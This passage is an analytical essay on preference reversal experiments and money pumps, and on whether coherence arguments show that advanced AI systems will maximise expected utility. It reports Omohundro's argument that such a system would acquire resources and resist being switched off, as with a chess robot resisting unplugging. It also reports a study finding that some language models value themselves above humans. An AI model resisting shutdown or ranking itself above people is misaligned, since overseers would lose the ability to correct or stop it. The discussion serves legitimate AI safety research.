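Outside the laboratory, few people trade with someone who knows which option they chose and what price they put on each. Loomes and colleagues point out that such open money pumps occur mainly in confidence tricks, and that people probably resist those more by following simple rules, such as ignoring unsolicited offers, than by having consistent preferences. A pump also requires exclusive access to the victim. If one trader charges $6 for a bet that others sell for $4, the customer can go elsewhere. Competition therefore tends to eliminate money pumps even when customers' preferences remain inconsistent.

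In 1994 the economist Peter Bohm looked for reversals in a sale of two used cars, a dependable Volvo and a more enjoyable but less reliable Opel. Of 26 Swedish students who chose between the cars and bid for both, 22 made bids that agreed with their choices, and the other 4 bid the same amount for each. Braga doubted that economists could learn much about gambles from this result. The students had five days to consider a single pair, and the Opel's advantage was driving pleasure, which is no easier to express in money than the Volvo's reliability.

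Cox and Grether (1996), in *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, tested the familiar bets in a market with no money pump. In one of their auctions, five subjects each owned the same bet and stated an asking price. The subject with the lowest asking price sold the bet at the second-lowest price, and the other four played it. As with the BDM procedure, sellers did best by stating their true price. Subjects went through five auctions of each bet, learning the result each time, and then chose between the two bets.

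In the first auction with real incentives, 75.0% of those who chose the P bet reversed, compared with 8.3% of those who chose the $ bet. By the fifth auction, the rates were 27.8% and 33.3%. Out of 60 choices, predicted reversals fell from 27 to 10, while unpredicted ones rose from 2 to 8. The usual asymmetry had gone, but 18 of the 60 choices still contradicted the prices. The asymmetry remained in a group that priced the bets five times under the BDM procedure, although that group's final figures come from only 20 choices.

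### Prices that follow the market

The fading asymmetry looks like discovery, but it could also arise if sellers copied the market. Loomes and colleagues call this a shaping effect: people who are unsure what something is worth move their asks towards the last market price, even though it contains no information about its value to them. Tufano (2008), in *Are 'True' Preferences Revealed in Repeated Markets?*, gives a simple version:

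new ask = old ask + θ × (last market price − old ask)

Here θ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far the seller moves towards the price.

Suppose five people ask $2, $3, $6, $8 and $10 for a $ bet. The market price is the second-lowest ask, $3. If θ is one half, the woman who asked $6 asks $4.50 in the second auction, then $3.75, $3.38 and $3.19. Asks for the P bet vary less because its modest prize limits them. If they are $3.50, $3.60, $3.80, $3.90 and $4, the market price is $3.60, and someone who started at $3.80 asks $3.61 in the fifth auction. A woman who chose the P bet, but first asked $3.80 for it and $6 for the $ bet, would no longer reverse by the fifth auction, although she had learned nothing about her preferences.

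In this kind of auction the market price is below the middle ask, so copying it lowers asks overall. The drop is largest for the $ bet, where asks are most spread out. Cox and Grether found that their subjects' asks were related to earlier market prices.

To remove this bias, Loomes and colleagues set the price at the median, so that copying would pull high asks down and low asks up. Their 175 students traded in groups of five or seven. The $ bet gave a 19% chance of £18 and the P bet an 81% chance of £4. Each student had six rounds of buying and six of selling for each bet, then chose between the bets. At the end, the experimenters drew one round or the choice and carried it out for real. The table gives the number of students who reversed.

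| Prices used | Predicted, round 1 | Predicted, round 6 | Unpredicted, round 1 | Unpredicted, round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling | 49 | 42 | 10 | 19 |
| Buying | 39 | 41 | 10 | 12 |

Selling reversals became somewhat less asymmetric, but their total rose from 59 to 61. Buying reversals hardly changed. The asymmetry also remained among the students whose bids or asks were closest to the market price, where market discipline should be strongest.

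In the first round, the students asked on average £1.46 more to sell the $ bet than they offered to buy it, and by the sixth round the difference had fallen to 53p. Loomes and colleagues suggest that people learn to stop bargaining once they understand how an auction works, but cannot learn from the auction that they have overvalued the $ bet relative to the P bet. A seller who asks £6 for a bet worth £3 to her misses a worthwhile sale if the market price is £4, but she can recognise the mistake only if she already knows the bet is worth £3 to her.

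Tufano found strong evidence of copying with a different kind of good. He paid 200 students to drink a mixture of vinegar and Lucozade, a soft drink, at prices set in median-price auctions. He assigned students to markets at random, so their true valuations should have had the same average in every market. In the first period, differences between markets accounted for 17% of the variation in asks, no more than chance would explain. By the sixth period they accounted for 57%, because asks within each market had moved towards that market's price.

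Copying may not explain Cox and Grether's result, however. In their auctions, unlike those of Loomes and colleagues, four of the five sellers played the bet each time. A $ bet usually loses, so sellers may have lowered their bids after losing. In *Market experience eliminates some anomalies--and creates new ones*, Braga, Humphrey and Starmer (2009) tested both explanations in repeated auctions. They found little sign that people followed past prices but strong evidence that they lowered their bids after bad outcomes.

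A few rounds eliminated the usual reversals. With more rounds, the opposite kind appeared, as people who had chosen the $ bet came to price it below the P bet. If the auctions had been revealing what the bets were worth to people, prices should have settled once they matched people's choices.

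## What the experiments show about coherence arguments in AI risk

Chu and Chu's subjects became consistent when every contradiction cost them money. Some writers on AI risk expect such losses, or the prospect of them, to make advanced AI systems consistent too. Their argument has five steps:

1. Others can exploit an agent whose preferences are incoherent.
2. Exploitation costs the agent something it values.
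3. A capable agent will correct its preferences to avoid such losses, or training will correct them.
4. So an advanced AI system will act as if it maximises expected utility.
5. A system that acts this way may be dangerous.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made an early version of the coherence argument in *The Basic AI Drives* and summarised it in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). He argued that markets and natural selection remove only the weaknesses that competitors are already exploiting, while a self-improving AI system could examine its own design and remove weaknesses nobody had found yet, if this didn't take too many resources. The system would end up maximising expected utility, and most goals would then give it reasons to acquire resources and resist being switched off. For example, a robot built only to play chess would have a reason to resist being unplugged, because it couldn't win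 any more games afterwards.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, made the case at greater length in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). His example is a man who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. He pays a penny to swap a mushroom slice for pineapple, then accepts free swaps to onion and back to mushroom. Yudkowsky concluded that if people cannot see an advanced AI going in circles like this, expected utility is the obvious default for describing it. He conceded in a footnote that his demonstrations were intuitive arguments, not proofs.

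Yudkowsky had already used preference reversals to make the point in *Zut Allais!* (2008), where he described the cycle of trades, quoted Sarah Lichtenstein's interview at length and wrote that tolerating reversals "makes a mockery of claims to optimization". He introduced the interview by describing gamblers who played for real money in Las Vegas, which implies that the man she questioned was one of them. The transcript that Lichtenstein and Slovic released identifies him as a college student. The difference matters because the trades in the interview were hypothetical.

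### Holding people to their answers

Later experimenters took real money from subjects with inconsistent preferences, so exploitation is possible. But those subjects had agreed to trade on their stated answers.

Without such rules, most people who reverse their preferences would be harder to exploit. Tversky and colleagues found that reversals seldom involve choices that form a cycle. Mostly, people price the $ bet above a sum of cash that they would choose over the bet. If a trader offered them the $ bet at their own price, they would presumably keep their cash, so the money pump would never start.

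A preference reversal is therefore a weakness mainly when someone can hold a person to both their choice between the bets and the prices they put on them. An AI system would be as exposed as the experimental subjects if it had to honour every price it quoted, but it might not be if it treated each offer as a new choice.

### Whether foresight stops the pump

Philosophers have debated whether even an agent with truly cyclic preferences must lose money. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) argues that cyclic preferences are irrational but concedes that a person who knows all the offers in advance can avoid the standard pump.

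The student in the interview preferred the P bet but priced it at 400 points and the $ bet at 550. If he had known all three trades at the start, and his prices reflected real preferences, he would have seen that swapping the $ bet for the P bet meant giving up a bet worth 550 points to him for one he would then sell for 401. He would have refused and kept the $ bet, having paid no more than he thought it was worth.

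The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz answered this objection with a pump that repeats an offer when the agent rejects it, up to three offers in all. Refusing an offer only delays accepting it, so an agent who reasons backwards from the last offer accepts all three trades. As Gustafsson explains, this argument requires the agent to expect to choose rationally later even after making an irrational choice, and it is not clear why anyone should expect that.

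Gustafsson's preferred version avoids this assumption by asking for payment first. In terms of the two bets, suppose the student owns the P bet. He prefers it to the $ bet, prefers the $ bet to 475 points, and prefers 475 points to the P bet. He knows that he will receive these offers in order, and that accepting any of them ends the sequence:

1. Pay one point and keep the P bet.
2. Swap the P bet for the $ bet.
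3. Sell the P bet for 475 points.

He would accept the last offer, because he prefers 475 points to the P bet. So the second offer is a choice between the $ bet and 475 points, and he would take the $ bet. The first offer is therefore a choice between the $ bet and the P bet less one point. If he prefers the P bet by more than a point, he pays the point, even though he could have kept the P bet without paying by refusing all three offers.

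This is a good argument that something is wrong with his preferences, but Gustafsson says explicitly that it does not show such preferences are likely to have bad effects. He holds that preferences are irrational if they would force a loss in some possible situation, however improbable. A prediction about AI systems depends on which situations they will actually meet. Training cannot penalise a weakness that never causes a loss during training. That leaves Omohundro's hope that a system will find such weaknesses by examining itself, and repair them if the repair takes few enough resources.

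Some human evidence suggests that anticipating a money pump can work. Cherry and Shogren's subjects became more consistent after hearing an explanation of the pump, without losing any money. But two of the students interviewed in 1971 also heard an explanation and refused to change anything.

### Two ways to stop losing

An agent can avoid losses without making its preferences coherent. The student could have protected himself in either of two ways.

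He could have made his answers consistent by changing one of them, for example by lowering his price for the $ bet to 399 points. Raising his price for the P bet above 550 would also have worked, but it would have been foolish, since that bet could pay at most 400.

Or he could have kept all three answers and refused any trade that led into a losing cycle. Refusing the swap would have been soon enough, but if he had waited until Lichtenstein offered 401 points for the P bet, he would already have paid 550 for a bet that could not win that much.

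Both methods stop the losses, but only a changed answer gives a single ranking. If he merely refuses trades, he still prefers the P bet to the $ bet, values the $ bet at 550 points and values the P bet at 400. A utility function u would have to satisfy

u(P bet) > u($ bet) = u(550 points) > u(400 points) = u(P bet),

which is impossible.

Chu and Chu required their subjects to trade, so the subjects could not avoid losing money by refusing. The experiment shows how quickly people change their answers when that is the only way to stop losing money, but it cannot show whether people, or AI systems, would do so if they could decline to trade.

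Gustafsson would object that refusal fails against the pump in which the student is asked to pay first. To keep the P bet for nothing, the student must plan to refuse every offer, and then refuse 475 points for a bet he values at 400. Philosophers call sticking to such a plan resolute choice. Gustafsson rejects it because he thinks a rational choice depends only on what can still happen. But an engineer could build a system that sticks to its plans, whether or not philosophers consider that rational.

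### Consistent prices without expected utility

Even an agent that changes its answers may still not maximise expected utility. A person's prices can agree with all her choices while her preferences violate the independence axiom. Yudkowsky's 2017 essay uses a version of the Allais paradox, a well-known demonstration of such violations. Many people prefer 1A to 1B but 2B to 2A. The table uses invented prices to show how someone with those preferences could still have no preference reversals.

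| Gamble | Prize and chance of winning | Her price | Her choice in the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | $1 million for certain | $1,000,000 | Chosen |
| 1B | 90% chance of $5 million | $900,000 | Rejected |
| 2A | 50% chance of $1 million | $300,000 | Rejected |
| 2B | 45% chance of $5 million | $400,000 | Chosen |

In each pair she puts the higher price on the gamble she chooses, so she would lose no money in Chu and Chu's test. But if winning nothing has a utility of zero, her first choice implies that u($1 million) > .9 × u($5 million). Her second implies that .45 × u($5 million) > .5 × u($1 million), which doubles to .9 × u($5 million) > u($1 million), so no utility function fits both choices.

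*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* describes a way to exploit someone who prefers gamble 1A to 1B but 2B to 2A. She gets nothing if a coin lands heads. If it lands tails, she plays 1A or 1B, depending on a switch that starts at A. Before the toss, she is in effect choosing between 2A and 2B, so she pays a penny to move the switch to B. If the coin lands tails, she is choosing between 1A and 1B, so she pays another penny to move it back to A.

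She is two cents poorer, but a commenter on *Zut Allais!* pointed out that this kind of pump works only once. To repeat it, the exploiter would have to take away a guaranteed prize, and she would resist that. The preference reversal experiments did not penalise such inconsistencies, so they provide no evidence that losses would remove them.

### Agents that cannot compare two options

Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, attacks the mathematical basis of the argument. Its proponents often cite von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which states that an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. The theorem does not mention exploitation, so anyone who wants to show that incoherent agents lose money has to argue separately for each axiom.

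Thornley concentrates on completeness, which requires an agent to prefer one of any two options or to be indifferent between them. Some agents may do neither. Suppose a woman has to choose between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album and prefers neither. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it. If she still has no preference with the dollar added, she has what philosophers call a preferential gap.

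A trader might try to exploit the gap by offering her two trades. She owns the egg and is willing to swap it for the album, since she does not prefer the egg. She is then willing to swap the album for the egg less a dollar, since she does not prefer the album to that either. After both trades, she is down a dollar. But her preferences do not require her to make the second trade. Thornley proposes that after turning down an option, she never choose anything she likes strictly less than that option. Once she has given up the egg, she will therefore refuse the egg less a dollar. This policy never requires her to act against a preference, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows what offers are coming and she can reason backwards from them.

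Gustafsson agrees that this is a poor scheme for an exploiter, who may end up with the egg in exchange for the album. But he thinks a philosophical problem remains. If paying for something she could have kept for free is irrational, then either one of her choices or the preferences behind them must be irrational, but neither trade looks irrational on its own. This is a reason to doubt that incomplete preferences are rational, but it gives an AI system that follows Thornley's policy no incentive to complete them.

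Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that at least one coherence theorem exists. Suppose an agent has a definite sum it would pay, or demand, for every possible change from one state of the world to another. If no cycle of changes can make it pay a positive total, its preferences must be transitive in a certain sense. Thornley accepted the proof but noted that it does not establish that the agent maximizes expected utility. Shah acknowledged that the theorem also assumes completeness, because the agent has a price for every change. They eventually agreed on the mathematics and differed mainly over whether earlier writers had made a serious mistake.

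The reversal experiments cannot show whether losing money would make people's preferences complete, because subjects had to answer even if they could not compare the options. Grether and Plott's subjects could say they were indifferent between two bets, but not that they were unable to compare them, and everyone had to name a price. A subject with no settled view of whether the $ bet was better than $4, $5 or $6 still had to pick a figure. Some of the contradictions experimenters found may have come from forcing such people to answer.

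However, Thornley's policy would not have helped the student in the interview, because his strict preferences formed a cycle and the policy assumes that there are no such cycles.

### Whether a utility maximiser must pursue goals

Shah argued that even if exploitation did turn AI systems into expected utility maximisers, this alone would not make them dangerous. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarises him as saying that any behaviour maximises some utility function, but not all behaviour pursues a goal. For example, a creature that twitches on the ground maximises a function that assigns 1 to exactly those twitches and 0 to everything else. Likewise, the student's loss of 149 points would be the best possible result under a function that assigns 1 to answering as he did.

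Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replied that the important question is which behaviour becomes more likely. She imagines an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for less than the original $5 membership offered. Although an observer could invent a utility function that makes this sequence ideal, the program or its makers have a reason to change how it decides if its internal workings actually favour saving the user money.

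Grace expects such changes to be small and to reduce waste, which would usually make a system better at pursuing the goals it already has. The experiments modestly support this, since Cherry and colleagues' subjects mostly became consistent by lowering an inflated price and did not acquire strange new tastes. But the subjects had always wanted money, so they did not need to get a goal from the money pump.

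She is less sure how strong the pressure is. It has evidently not been strong enough to make humans coherent, although she cautions that engineers may quickly achieve what evolution did not. The experiments suggest that its strength depends heavily on how losses arise. Direct losses soon made Chu and Chu's subjects consistent, whereas repeated median-price auctions did not reduce the number of reversals. Training that penalised each contradiction would resemble Chu and Chu's experiment, while training that rewarded only overall success might resemble the auctions.

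Shah also thinks there are plausible reasons other than coherence to expect AI systems to pursue goals, so the weakness of the coherence argument is no evidence that these systems will be safe.

### Evidence from language models

Researchers can now test AI systems for coherence directly. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) sampled language models' preferences independently of one another and checked whether a utility function could describe them. They found that the preferences were highly coherent, and more so in larger models. They also found troubling values, in some cases that models valued themselves above humans, and proposed methods for controlling models' values.

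The result supports the prediction that more capable systems will look more like utility maximisers. It gives weaker support to the explanation that the threat of exploitation makes them coherent, because coherence could rise with scale for other reasons.

People can make coherent choices and still show preference reversals. Loomes and Pogrebna's subjects rarely made cyclic choices, yet most of them chose the P bet while valuing the $ bet more highly. A language model could likewise choose consistently among gambles and still price them in a different order.

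*Mimicry without understanding* (2026) tests for a different inconsistency. The researchers told language models that two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, exchange one for one, and that people had preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. The models then chose between lotteries and safe amounts, to test whether they would favour the currency people reportedly preferred. An agent with this preference would be easy to pump, because it would trade 12 Tanas for 11 Tenits, change them back into 11 Tanas and end up one Tana poorer. However, the lottery questions only had the models choose between options, without putting a price on them.

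There is no known direct test of preference reversal in language models, but one would be easy to design. Experimenters could ask a model many times to choose between a P bet and a $ bet, ask it to price each bet in separate conversations, and then offer it the losing cycle of trades. They would need to let the model refuse trades, and then ask for its choices and prices again. If it had stopped losing money but still chose the P bet while pricing the $ bet higher, it would have avoided exploitation without becoming an expected utility maximiser.
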